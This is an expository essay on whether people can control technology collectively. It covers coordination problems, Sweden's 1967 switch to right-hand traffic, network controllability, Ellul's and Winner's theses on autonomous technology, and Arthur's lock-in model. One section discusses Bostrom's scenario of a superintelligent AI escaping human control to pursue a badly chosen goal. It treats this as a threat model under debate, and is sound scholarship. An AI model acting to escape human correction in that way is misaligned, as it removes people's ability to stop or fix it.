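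Small groups of strangers do sometimes act together without an organisation. In a 1970 article, the philosopher Virginia Held imagined seven strangers in a subway car, one of whom beats and strangles another while the other five do nothing for five minutes. In the case as Lawford-Smith quotes it, none of the five could have stopped the attacker alone, but two or more very probably could have, without serious injury. Held considered the five morally responsible for failing to act as a group. They could all be expected to want the attack to stop, and it was obvious what to do.

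Lawford-Smith grants that people can act together reliably in such cases, but she thinks the cases are special because they require a shared aim and roles that are either the same for everyone or obvious. The drivers share an aim of sorts, since they all want to arrive sooner. But their roles are neither the same nor obvious, because half of them must go north and half south, and nothing about a particular driver shows which way that driver should go.

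Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, quotes Held's suggestion that when the right action is not obvious, each of the strangers may be responsible for not acting to turn them into an organised group. In Schmid's changed version of the story, one passenger appeals to the others for help, and they look away until the police arrive. Schmid thinks that the passengers still failed together, but that the one who asked did nothing wrong. Whether or not he is right about the blame, that passenger did everything possible to create a group, and no group formed.

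Lawford-Smith sees a regress here. Nobody can form a group alone, so whether a person should try depends on whether she expects others to join in. If they seem unwilling, she might first try to make them willing, but that may also need other people's help. In practice, the regress often stops when somebody shouts "you two, take his arms" and they do. It stops more easily among seven people in one carriage than among 4,000 in separate cars.

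#### Whether an unorganised group has abilities at all

Philosophers disagree about how to describe a crowd like the 4,000 drivers. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, holds that it has abilities. On her analysis, a group that is not itself an agent can produce an outcome if each member can do their part in a pattern of behavior that would robustly secure it. By this standard, humanity is able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. Collins points out that nobody would doubt this ability if aliens threatened to destroy the planet unless people did it. She thinks this way of speaking is politically useful because it stops people from claiming to be unable when they are only unwilling.

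Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, objects that an ability is a power that its holder can choose to exercise, and a mere plurality of people has no single will with which to choose. She asks us to imagine a very large number of hopeless darts players. If each has one chance in a hundred of hitting the bull's-eye, then 500 of them throwing once each will hit it at least once with a probability of

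1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

The result is robust, so Albertzart argues that Collins has to count it as an ability of the group, although it is only luck repeated many times. Albertzart would keep the term "joint ability" for things that people do together with a shared goal and some awareness of one another's intentions. Each person then has an ability to act with the others, but it depends on the others' willingness, which that person does not control.

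This dispute hardly matters for the question of control, because a controller has to be able to choose goals, and Collins herself argues that groups like "humanity" cannot make decisions. By her reasoning, a driver who resolves to turn left if the car ahead turns left has not made a joint decision with that car's driver, even if each is watching the other's indicator. So the 4,000 drivers may have the ability to travel in 65 minutes and still not control whether they do.

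The reply does show that something can be done about the 80-minute journey, but the drivers lack an organisation. By Lawford-Smith's conditions, they would need common goals, a procedure for assigning roles, someone to assign them, and people who take the results into account when they decide what to do. She doesn't think that forming such a group is especially hard, but it plausibly would be hard to get 4,000 people to join it and obey it when any one of them could save 25 minutes by disobeying.

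### Sweden changes sides

Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, although all their neighbours drove on the right. More than 90 per cent of Swedish drivers had cars with the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. These drivers had a poor view of oncoming traffic, which made overtaking on narrow roads dangerous.

No single driver could switch traffic from the left side of the road to the right. Anyone who began driving on the right would have met the other cars head-on. All the drivers together could make the change, and the strategy was very simple, but they needed to act at the same moment, and each needed to be sure that the others would.

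In a non-binding referendum in 1955, 83 per cent of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament approved the change to driving on the right anyway in May 1963. By then the number of cars had tripled to 1.5 million, and forecasters expected 2.8 million by 1975. The government set up a commission to manage the change and, on the advice of psychologists, began a four-year education programme. The commission put its campaign logo on milk cartons and underwear, and Swedish television held a contest for a song about keeping to the right.

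Crews removed or replaced about 350,000 road signs. They put up a second set of traffic signals at every intersection and wrapped them in black plastic. They also painted new road markings and covered them with black tape. Bus operators bought more than 1,000 new buses with doors on the right and rebuilt some 8,000 old ones. Several cities replaced trams with buses.

On Sunday 3 September 1967, the Swedish authorities banned non-essential traffic from 1:00 to 6:00 a.m., and for longer in Stockholm and Malmö. Any vehicle still on the road had to stop at 4:50, cross carefully to the right-hand side, and stop again until 5:00.

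The police recorded 157 minor accidents that day, 32 of which injured somebody. On the Monday there were 125 accidents, none of them fatal, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. Motor insurance claims fell by 40 per cent, probably because nervous drivers were more careful, but returned to normal within six weeks. By 1969 accident rates were back to their earlier level.

The drivers lacked a decision, a date and good reason to expect that everyone else would comply, and the state supplied all three. Once the other cars have moved to the right, every driver wants to be there too, so the new rule needs little enforcement. The city in Braess's example would not have this advantage. If it announced that half the commuters should take the northern route, each of them could save 25 minutes by ignoring the announcement. The city would have to close the shortcut or charge a toll that drivers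 thought worse than the lost time.

Sweden's government controlled which side of the road people used, but it did not gain lasting control over accidents, and the voters of 1955 did not get the outcome they had voted for. A state can therefore control something its drivers cannot, without the drivers gaining any control as a group.

### Steering the whole through a few of its parts

Control of every part may not be enough to control the whole, and it isn't necessary either. For example, the Swedish government decided which side of the road everyone drove on without deciding where they went. Even someone who wants to set the state of every part may need to control only a few directly, because those parts affect the others.

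Control theorists study this with networks. The simplest model is

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x lists the states of the N nodes, A records how strongly each node affects the others, u contains the signals that a controller sends in from outside, and B says which nodes receive them. The network is controllable if suitable signals can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. The standard test for this requires every number in A, and for large real networks these numbers are often unknown.

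Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) avoided the difficulty by asking only which links exist, a property called structural controllability. Their result, as *Optimality of Fast Matching Algorithms for Random Networks* (2015) states it, is that the smallest number of independent controllers is

max{1, N − |M*|}

where M* is a maximum matching, the largest set of links in which no two links start at the same node or end at the same node, and |M*| is the number of links in it. The nodes at which no link in the matching ends are the ones that need a signal of their own. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) calls them driver nodes, and explains that finding a maximum matching spares the analyst from searching through every combination of nodes.

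A chain of five nodes, each pointing to the next, has four links. No two links share a start or an end, so all four belong to the matching, which leaves 5 − 4 = 1 node to control directly. A controller who pushes the first node can steer all five, and the same would be true of a chain of a thousand.

A hub that points at N − 1 leaves is the opposite case. Every link starts at the hub, so a matching can contain only one of them, and the network needs N − 1 drivers. Two of the leaves are enough to show why. If the hub's state is x₁, the leaves change according to

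dx₂/dt = ax₁ and dx₃/dt = bx₁.

It follows that bx₂ − ax₃ never changes, whatever the controller does to the hub, so the controller can move both leaves but can't move one without the other. When a and b are equal, the difference between the two leaves stays fixed.

This helps explain why driver nodes tend to avoid the hubs, which many people find surprising. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) reports this pattern in both models and real networks. It also reports that dense, homogeneous networks need only a few drivers, and that the number depends mainly on how many links each node has.

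#### Nodes that change by themselves

Cowan and colleagues disputed that last finding in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2011). In the hub example, a leaf that receives no signal keeps its state for ever. Many real things change on their own, as when a hot cup cools or people forget a rumour. A modeller can represent this tendency as a link from a node to itself.

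These self-links change the count completely. If every node has one, the N self-links already form a matching, because each starts and ends at a different node. Then N − N = 0, and the formula gives one driver for any network at all. In the hub example the leaves now follow

dx₂/dt = −px₂ + ax₁ and dx₃/dt = −qx₃ + bx₁

and if p and q differ, one leaf forgets faster than the other. A controller can use the difference in timing to set them separately, with a signal to the hub alone. The same drawing of a hub and its leaves can therefore need N − 1 drivers or one, depending on a fact about the nodes that the drawing may leave out.

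The term "one driver" can also mislead, because it doesn't specify how many nodes the driver must be connected to. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes driver nodes, which count the independent signals, from driven nodes, which receive them. With a self-link on every node, the matching theorem yields a single driver connected to all N nodes. A person with one dial could then control the whole network, provided somebody had first wired the dial to every node. For the hub, a wire to the centre is enough, but a set of nodes with no links between them would need a wire to each.

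#### From networks to societies

The formula sets a stricter standard than most purposes require, because controllability means being able to reach every possible state, and nobody who governs a society needs that. If drivers were leaves around a hub, with no tendencies of their own, the Swedish government would have needed almost as many separate signals as drivers to put each one on whichever side of the road it chose. But it wanted them all on the same side, and one broadcast could do that.

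In other ways, the formula overstates how much control is possible in practice. It shows that a suitable signal exists for almost any link strengths, but calculating that signal requires knowing the strengths. A controller who doesn't know them has, in Naumov and Tao's terms, a strategy without knowing how to use it. The signal may also be impractical. If the states of the two leaves decay at almost the same rate, driving them to different values takes a very strong signal or a very long time.

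The model is also linear, so doubling a signal doubles its effect. *Why we live in hierarchies* defends this assumption by citing work in which Slotine and Li say that the controllability of a nonlinear system resembles that of a linear one in many respects. The assumption is reasonable for small adjustments around a steady state, but much less so for a change as large as giving up the car.

People also respond to attempts to control them. Voters, employees and customers often notice that somebody is steering them, resent it, and start listening to someone else, so the fixed links in A describe a society poorly. The models still give a good reason to doubt that the difficulty of steering a system grows just with the number of its parts, since a chain of a thousand nodes can be easier to steer than a hub with ten leaves. But to count the driver nodes in the car system, someone would first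 have to choose a number to describe the state of an insurer or a suburb, and it isn't obvious that any single number could describe it.

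## The argument that technology as a whole is out of control

In the network models, a controller stands outside the network and sends signals into it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul denied that anyone stands outside modern technology. In a 1954 book, later translated as *The Technological Society*, he argued that people can direct a particular machine or method but not the technological system it belongs to.

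### Ellul's account of technique

Ellul called technology as a whole "technique", by which he meant much more than machinery. He counted any operation that follows a method to reach an end as a technique, even striking a flint to make a spark. He defined modern technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field, so it includes accounting, advertising and policing as well as engines.

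According to Heystee's *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (2023), Ellul thought that people in earlier societies used techniques in only a few areas of life, had few means to choose from, hardly tried to perfect them, and learned little from other places. A community could therefore fit its techniques to the life it wanted. Ellul thought this ended around 1800, when five conditions happened to coincide: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society flexible enough to reorganize, and a clear intention to apply technique.

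Ellul argued that people have since then chosen their methods almost automatically. In his view, an engineer who measures two ways of doing a job and finds one more efficient has no decision left to make, just as no one decides whether 4 is greater than 3. The engineer still signs the order, but Ellul thought a person in this position was only "a device for recording effects and results".

Techniques also multiply, in a process that Ellul called self-augmentation. The internal combustion engine made both the car and the submarine possible. Cars brought pollution, traffic jams and urban sprawl, as *Technique and Control* points out, and people looked for more techniques to deal with these problems. Because an advance in one field often sets off several in others, Ellul thought that technique as a whole grows geometrically. If each technique led to two more, a single technique would lead to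 1,024 new ones in the tenth round.

Ellul concluded that technique is autonomous in practice and in morals. In practice, he thought, technical problems shape politics and economics more than politics and economics shape technique. For example, he held that people moved to the cities mainly because factories made more goods than the old arrangements could distribute and consume, even if the factory owners' motive was wealth. He considered technique morally autonomous because people judge technical questions only by technical standards. On this view, the objection that the efficient method is cruel or ugly does not count against using it.

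### Why control of one technique leaves the rest alone

Ellul accepted that people make choices about technology and that any single technique may run into barriers. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, defends him against critics who think he forgot that governments fund some research and refuse to fund other research. Ellul claimed that all techniques together, the ensemble, progress without limit, and that particular choices are insignificant at that level.

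One reason is that if one person withholds a contribution, someone else can usually supply it. In 1945 the physicist Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission, were prisoners of the Allies when they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima. As Winner retells it, Heisenberg told the other prisoners that if Hahn had not discovered fission, Fermi or Joliot might have done so a few years later. On this view, Hahn's control over his own research did not give him control over whether anyone would discover fission.

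Ellul also thought that techniques depend on one another too closely for anyone to keep the good ones and discard the rest. The usual ways of restraining a technique are also techniques. A planning office that restricts an industry uses statistics, forecasts and procedures, so it adds to the whole body of techniques while limiting one part of it. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) went further and described technology as an environment that people live in and cannot do without, and no longer something they take up for work or amusement and then put down.

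Ellul often wrote as if technique were alive. *Technique and Control* quotes a passage in which he compares it to an organism that "maps its own route". Heystee thinks Ellul did not mean this literally, since technique exists only where people practise it or machines carry it out. Winner similarly remarks that a problem with steering does not mean that the car literally drives itself, and he describes self-augmentation as the work of thousands of scientists and technicians, supported by beliefs that most people share.

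Ellul meant literally that individual choices do not alter the direction of the whole, even if the organism is a metaphor. He followed the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that a society is a reality of its own and more than the sum of its members.

### Three beliefs that Winner doubts

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, admits that the idea of technology escaping human direction is "patently bizarre" on the surface. He wants to know why so many intelligent people have held it. His answer is that their experience no longer fits three beliefs that used to be common sense:

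- people know best what they have made;
- people have firm control of what they have made;
- tools are neutral, and do good or harm depending on how people use them.

The claims that people understand technology, that they control it, and that it is neutral are true enough of a carpenter and a table. The carpenter knows how the table fits together, can take it apart, and can use it for a dinner or a card game. But most people understand very little of the technology around them and are helpless when it breaks. Large systems such as motorways and weapons programmes seem to expand under their own momentum, and managers need further layers of technology to coordinate the layers they already have. Winner also questions neutrality, asking who would call the machinery of the industrial age neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society.

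People as a group know how their telephones work, in Naumov and Tao's generous sense of pooled knowledge. But Winner argues that no single person has all of this knowledge, so nobody can use it to judge the whole.

### Snowmobiles and technological drift

Winner offers several explanations of how people lose control of technology, one of which he calls technological drift. People adopt many technologies for narrow reasons, the effects combine in unexpected ways, and a society ends up in a state that nobody chose.

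His example is the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolts, a reindeer-herding people in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland. A schoolteacher brought in a snowmobile for fishing trips. Herders soon saw that snowmobiles would let them round up the reindeer in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept them close to the animals. The tame reindeer went wild. Fertility fell, possibly because the mechanised round-ups strained pregnant females, and the herds shrank. Families who could not afford to buy and run snowmobiles sold their animals and left herding, and a highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal.

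The Skolts chose snowmobiles, but they did not choose the effects snowmobiles had on their society. They might have been able to control those effects by limiting the machines to certain uses, if they had known what was coming. Winner himself thinks that people could have foreseen and prevented many of the effects they call unintended, such as the rising noise of cities. He says unintended consequences are "not not intended", because hardly anyone plans to avoid them. In drift of this kind, people have the ability to control a technology but do not use it.

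### Spinning machines and the technological imperative

The technological imperative is that someone who wants X and has chosen a means to X must also supply whatever the chosen means requires.

Winner takes his main illustration from the economic historian David Landes. Textile machines needed power, which came from coal-burning steam engines. The engines and machines were made of iron, and making iron took more coal. Steam power allowed owners to gather factories in cities, which then needed iron for buildings, water pipes and sewers. Moving materials and goods required railways and steamships, which used still more iron and coal. The manufacturers who bought the first spinning machines wanted to make yarn and did not plan for railways.

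The word "imperative" makes this sound more compelling than it is. The requirement is conditional:

if people want X, and use means M to get it, and M does not work without N, then they must provide N.

They can escape N by giving up X or by finding another means. Winner replies that these options close off as people come to depend on M for survival. Once a city runs on electricity, he thinks, anyone who questions the need for another power station will seem malicious or mad. How far the options close off depends on what people would lose by taking them, which we can't determine from the logic alone.

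### NASA and reverse adaptation

Winner uses "reverse adaptation" to mean "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". People normally think of the process the other way around, as choosing an end and then finding a means.

After NASA landed men on the Moon, it had a huge organisation and no comparable task for it. Its managers proposed a space shuttle, a new kind of aircraft, voyages to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies in space. According to Winner, the underlying argument was always that the country should not let such a fine team fall apart. The team had been built to reach the Moon, and its managers were now looking for projects that would keep it together. Winner suggests that, as a general rule, if a system matters to society and needs a new purpose to survive, society will support that purpose whatever its objective value.

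NASA's history fits this rule only in part, because the agency's wish for a mission influenced what the government did but did not decide it. The shuttle went ahead, but politicians cancelled the last planned Moon landings, and NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent by 1975.

Winner also finds reverse adaptation when large organisations control their markets, influence the politicians who regulate them, advertise to create the demand they serve, and announce shortages or threats that justify their growth. He notes that power companies spent millions promoting appliances that use a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

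### Complexity that people can see and complexity that they cannot

A modern society has so many specialised parts that nobody can follow how they all connect. Winner calls this manifest complexity. Concealed complexity arises when people move some of those connections into electronic equipment, where they are out of sight.

Booking a journey shows the difference. A clerk used to look up timetables, telephone other offices and fill in forms. A traveller might not have understood the whole arrangement, but a person carried out each step, and the traveller could ask that person about it. After the airlines moved reservations to computers, the traveller got an answer in seconds. But if the computer offered no seat, the clerk might know no more about the reason than the traveller did, and both had to trust the system.

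Winner thinks that this ignorance deprives people of agency. They enjoy what a system produces but have no part in designing it, running it or deciding what it should produce. His claim is weaker where people want only what the system already offers. Nobody needs to understand plumbing to use a tap, and not having to understand it leaves time for other things. Similarly, a traveller who wants a seat can control whether she gets one without knowing how the airline works. But if she wants airlines to stop overbooking, or towns to keep their railway stations, she needs to know whom to pressure and what they could do differently.

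The political scientist Charles Lindblom held that no one needs an overview, because agencies that each watch over one interest and adjust in small steps will together look after most of society's values. Winner is unconvinced. The commuters who all took the shortcut show one way Lindblom's scheme can fail, since each made a sensible small adjustment and everyone arrived later.

### The argument in steps

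Ellul and Winner do not hold exactly the same view. Winner thinks that Ellul confuses science with technique and makes claims that no evidence could refute, and he allows that people do choose some technological changes. But the two accounts share an argument:

1. Modern techniques depend on one another so closely that they form one system.
2. The present state of the system, and not anyone's wishes, determines what people add to it next.
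3. When people do choose, they choose the most efficient means, or they pursue wants that the existing means have produced.
4. Nobody can leave the system or redirect it from outside.
5. So nobody controls the system.

### Whether there is one system

Ellul's most striking example of interdependence is nuclear energy. He thought that atomic research could not have led to power stations without first leading to the bomb.

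Nuclear reactors came before the atomic bomb. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb test, and reactors produced the plutonium used in that test. The war explains why the American government wanted a bomb first. Many countries later built nuclear power stations without building bombs, although they drew on research that others had done partly for weapons. The two technologies were connected, but governments still had a choice.

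Winner gives another reason to doubt that there is one system. Ellul expected the state to bring all the large systems under a single plan. Winner replies that organisations big enough to bend politicians and markets to their own needs would also be big enough to resist a merger. He expects several powerful systems that get in one another's way. This picture is more believable than Ellul's. Control would still not be easy, but a government or a public would have the chance to play one system off against another.

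### Whether the last invention determines the next

The best evidence that inventions follow from the state of technique is that different people often make the same invention at about the same time. Winner reports that the anthropologist A. L. Kroeber collected such cases. If Alexander Graham Bell had not produced a telephone in 1876, Elisha Gray or someone else soon would have.

This shows that Bell was replaceable, but not that people had to adopt the telephone, or adopt it in the form they did. Hero of Alexandria built a simple steam engine in antiquity, but people only admired it. Winner adds that self-augmentation depends on three conditions: people who are willing to seek and use new techniques, organisations that develop them, and existing techniques to build on. The first two conditions depend on people, who can change them. In 1974 molecular biologists paused some of their research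 on DNA because they feared it was dangerous. Winner takes the shortness of the pause as a sign of how hard it is to stop research, but the biologists did stop, and they started again only after deciding that their safeguards were adequate.

Historians who call themselves social constructivists go further and look for choices at every step. In a well-known 1984 paper, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker examined the bicycle. Young sportsmen in the 1870s and 1880s liked the high-wheeled model, partly because it was dangerous. Women and older men thought it unsafe, and makers tried many designs to suit them. Inventors designed the air-filled tyre to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders who used it began to win. The low bicycle with air tyres looks like the obvious answer only in hindsight. Which design counted as better depended partly on who was buying and what they wanted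 a bicycle for.

Larger technologies have similar histories. The American military paid for early electronic computers because it wanted better artillery calculations, and the Department of Defense later paid for the network that became the Internet. In early modern Europe, printers, churches, states and scholars all used the printing press for their own purposes. *Technique and Control* observes that Ellul tended to play down the role of governments and businesses.

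In a 1993 article, Winner objected that the constructivists explain how a technology arises but neglect its later effects on people, and that they study the groups with a say in its design but ignore those without one. Both objections are fair, but neither restores the claim that the state of technique determines what comes next. A series of choices can still produce a result that nobody chose, as it did for the Skolts. Constructivist histories are therefore better evidence against inevitability than for control. More recently, the political scientist Allan Dafoe has defended a moderate determinism that relies on competition between groups and does not require technique to have a logic of its own.

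### Whether efficiency chooses for people

Ellul's comparison with 4 and 3 works only when there is a single scale. Suppose two factories each make a hundred shirts an hour. One uses ten workers and 50 kilograms of coal, and the other uses five workers and 100 kilograms. Neither is more efficient until somebody decides how to weigh an hour of work against a kilogram of coal.

Prices are the usual way to compare labor and coal. If workers earn $3 an hour and coal costs 20 cents a kilogram, the first factory costs $40 an hour to run and the second $35. If a tax doubles the price of coal, the costs become $50 and $55, and the ranking reverses. The owner's choice may be automatic in both cases, but the legislature's choice to tax coal was not, and the tax determined which factory was more efficient.

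Ellul could answer that legislators also choose taxes by calculation, and some do. But if he counts every calculation as technique, and says that a person who makes a real choice is not acting technically, then technical choices are automatic by definition. That would leave open the interesting question of how much of life people run this way.

The other half of the premise is that existing means have shaped what people want. Winner says that such wants are real but not independent. A person may long for an automatic garage door, but the firm that sells it helped to create that longing. He grants that people in every society have wanted roughly what was available, but thinks that modern firms create wants more deliberately. This seems right, but if outside influence were enough to make a want not a person's own, nobody would ever have had any wants of their own, and so nobody would ever have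 had control to lose.

### Who needs what "the system requires"

Seymour Melman, an economist who studied the American arms industry, disliked the idea that people are prisoners of their weapons. Winner quotes his reply: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Melman thought talk of a runaway weapons system distracts from the officials who run it and makes everyone else feel that nothing can be done.

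Winner's own examples often support Melman. He writes that the nation may not need a new fighter plane, but that the aerospace firms need the contracts, and that cities such as Los Angeles and Seattle need the firms. Saying "the system requires a new aircraft" leaves out the people whose jobs, profits and votes are at stake. Put in terms of people, "the grid requires another power station" means that customers will face blackouts unless the company builds a station or they use less electricity. The original sentence omits the option of using less.

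Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, is an extreme case. At his trial in Nuremberg he warned that nothing could stop unleashed technology and science from destroying humanity, and in his memoirs he partly blamed technology for the extent of the regime's crimes. Winner does not accept this excuse, but he is struck by how willingly audiences accepted it.

In *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, Vaccari (2020) argues that the tradition as a whole hides the forces that drive technological change by treating technology as an agent. Ellul meant to warn people, but Vaccari finds the same picture in later writers who celebrate technology, such as Ray Kurzweil, who expects machine and human intelligence to merge in a "Singularity", and Kevin Kelly, who called a book *What Technology Wants*. In Vaccari's view, the idea that technology advances by itself now serves entrepreneurs who want governments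 to leave markets alone.

Kurzweil's or Speer's use of an idea does not show that it is false. Heystee tries to answer the charge by rewriting Ellul's sentences about technique as sentences about people performing technical operations, but admits that this is not always possible. This is a sensible test, because if a claim about technology still holds when people are its subject, the figure of speech did no harm.

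Winner's better reply to Melman is that it often matters little who is in charge, because any intelligent person in the same position would make the same decision. A new minister of energy, for example, still has to maintain the electricity supply. If he is right, naming the officials is accurate but doesn't help much, since replacing them would change little. One could test this by looking at what happens when governments or owners change. Winner says his theory can be tested, but he does not carry out the tests.

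### Autonomous, or only costly to change

An autonomous technology would govern itself, so it would stay on its course even if people worked hard together to change it. Most of the evidence for autonomous technology supports only the weaker claim that change is difficult and few people attempt it.

Doug Hill explicitly adopts the weaker claim. In an essay on climate change for Cyborgology, he combines Winner's drift and imperative with the habits of mind that the historian Thomas Hughes included in technological momentum, and calls the result "de facto technological autonomy". Hill argues that people could in theory detach themselves from the systems they depend on, but in practice cannot because the disruption would be more than they could bear. He gives Japan's difficulty in abandoning nuclear power after the 2011 tsunami as an example. When a reader questioned the idea of autonomy, Hill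 answered that he had added "de facto" because people can always, in theory, take back control.

This version of the argument avoids the most serious objections because it does not assume that technology is alive or forms a single system, and it allows that people made choices all along. It also fits the definition of control as the ability to reliably achieve attainable goals. A society that would give up within a week on any attempt to live without electricity cannot reliably achieve that goal.

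But Hill's claim supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. He writes that the combined movement is irreversible, but his argument is about withdrawal. Someone who cannot bear to lose electricity may still be able to choose where it comes from, and more time makes a change easier to bear, as with petrol cars. It also matters who is affected, since an oil company's customers may be able to bear a disruption that the company cannot. De facto autonomy is therefore a matter of degree and has to be shown separately for each system, change and length of time.

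### Ellul and the fear of rogue AI

Heystee uses Ellul to criticise people who worry that an artificial intelligence may escape control, mainly the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Bostrom warned in 2014 that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue a badly chosen goal at their expense, for example by turning the planet into a paperclip factory.

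Heystee argues that Bostrom and the Center look for the danger in a particular machine, although switching off or reprogramming a machine could not end the general drive for efficiency. Heystee also argues that they wrongly assume people can still choose how AI develops, and that they place the loss of control in the future when it has already happened. Heystee would not call technology "rogue", because a rogue machine works against people, whereas most people in a technological society willingly contribute to it. Heystee calls technology "out of control" when it no longer serves human purposes and people have no obvious way to make it serve them again.

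The two sides are mostly talking about different kinds of control. Bostrom worries about instance-level control, which is whether people could stop or correct a particular AI system cleverer than they are, while Heystee worries about system-level control, which is control of the technological system a machine belongs to. A society that already lacks one kind has no less reason to worry about the other. Heystee accepts this and grants that Bostrom and the Center make a reasonable case about the machines.

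Heystee's explanation of where AI comes from is less convincing. Heystee attributes image recognition and language software to the technical problem of handling more and more data, not to curiosity or money. But companies decided to collect the data, and investors paid for the software because they expected a return. The Center did not overlook social pressures either, since Heystee cites the Center's own report for the observation that a drive for efficiency is likely to guide the development of AI at the expense of safety.

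They differ most over whether anyone can do anything about these pressures. Heystee expects calls for a pause in AI research to have little effect as long as society is organised around technique. A footnote cites Ellul's own concession that if enough individuals took a stand, they might change society's direction in ways no one could predict. If so, people have at least a collective ability to change course but, like the commuters, lack a way to use it together.

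## How a technology becomes locked in

Economists have described how people can lose control of a technology. Unlike Ellul, they do not assume that all technology forms one system with its own direction. Their account starts from increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more attractive to the next user as more people use it. Petrol cars, for example, are easier to fuel and repair where there are many filling stations and mechanics. Manufacturers also learn from use, so a design that sells well early may improve faster than its rivals.

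In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars are introduced all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first both sides carry some traffic, but when one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else joins it. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road, might settle which side wins. After that, offering individual drivers small rewards to change sides would not work, which is why Sweden had to switch all its drivers to the other side at the same moment.

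Arthur then built a model simple enough to follow one choice at a time. According to IIASA, the research institute near Vienna that issued the paper, it took six years and 14 rewrites to become the journal article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People come to the market one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each has to choose A or B immediately and keep it. Half are type R and naturally prefer A, and half are type S and naturally prefer B. An observer knows all this but can't tell which type will come next.

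The value of a technology to a person has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of earlier adopters:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| Type S | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. Under increasing returns, r and s are positive. Each person chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at the time.

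Only A's lead, d = nA − nB, affects the choice. A person of type R chooses A as long as aR + r·nA is greater than bR + r·nB, which rearranges to

d > (bR − aR)/r.

In the same way, a person of type S chooses B as long as

d < (bS − aS)/s.

The first limit is below zero and the second is above it. Between them, everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead rises by one when a type R person arrives and falls by one when a type S person does. The lead follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. If it passes the upper limit, even type S people choose A, so every new arrival adds to the lead and it never falls back. If it passes the lower limit, even type R people choose B, and the lead keeps falling. The limits are called absorbing barriers because the random walk ends when it reaches one.

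Under diminishing returns, r and s are negative and the barriers push the walk back. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns because builders use the best dam sites first, so each further dam costs more. The leading technology becomes less attractive, and the two technologies end up sharing the market about equally, so early accidents make no lasting difference.

### A worked example

Suppose each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the value of a technology for both types, so r = s = 0.1. Ignoring other users, type R people value A at 2.05 more than B, and type S people value B at 3.05 more than A. The barriers for A's lead over B are therefore −2.05/0.1 = −20.5 and 3.05/0.1 = 30.5. Since the lead is always a whole number, the market locks in to A when A is 31 adopters ahead and to B when B is 21 ahead.

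Let p(x) be the chance that A wins from a lead of x. The next arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead, so p(x) lies exactly halfway between p(x − 1) and p(x + 1). It therefore rises in a straight line, from 0 at −21 to 1 at +31:

p(x) = (x + 21)/52

From an even start, A wins with probability 21/52, or about 0.40. An early lead of ten raises this to 31/52, or about 0.60. Lock-in takes an average of 651 adoptions, the product of the distances to the two barriers (21 × 31).

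The order in which people arrive can determine which technology they all choose. If 31 people of type R arrive before 31 of type S, all 62 choose A, but if the S group arrives first, all 62 choose B.

If the values are sums of money, B is also the better technology overall. Compared with a market locked in to A with the same number of users, a market locked in to B leaves each type R person 2.05 worse off and each type S person 3.05 better off, an average gain of 0.5. The market still locks in to A about 40 per cent of the time. Nobody made a mistake or was forced into anything, and everyone has full control of the machine they bought. But no adopter chose which technology would take the whole market, and most arrived too late to affect the outcome.

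Now suppose A has built up a lead of 100, and a government wants people to choose B. A's larger following is worth 10 to a type S person, who would otherwise prefer B by 3.05, so she now prefers A by 6.95. A subsidy on B of less than 6.95 therefore changes nobody's choice. A subsidy of 7 would win her over, but a type R person would still choose A. If the type R person arrives first, A's lead rises to 101 and the subsidy is no longer enough to win her over.

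To be certain of a reversal, the government would have to pay the next person more than 12.05, and each later person a little less, until B was 21 ahead. This would take 121 payments totalling about 732. At the start, when neither technology was ahead, 21 payments totalling about 22 would have been enough. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to act at the start. He concedes that the government may not know which technology will turn out better, and David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, thought this was usually the case.

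### What the model leaves out

Chance matters so much in the example partly because the two types are equally common. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* also gives a formula for unequal numbers. If 55 per cent of arrivals are of type R, A's chance of winning rises from 40 to about 98.5 per cent, and if 55 per cent are of type S, it falls to about 0.2 per cent. Small events have the most influence when adopters are closely divided. Arthur also notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of further adoption run out.

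Lock-in does not require chance. In Arthur's second example, everyone has the same tastes, and after n earlier adoptions A is worth 10 + 0.1n and B is worth 4 + 0.3n. The first person chooses A, which makes A better for the second person, and no one ever adopts B. A hundred adopters of A receive a total of 1,495, but they would have received 1,885 if they had all chosen B. An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events. The order of arrival makes no difference here, so this is lock-in without path dependence. In *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, Scott Page (2005) argues more generally that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, although many writers treat the two as the same thing.

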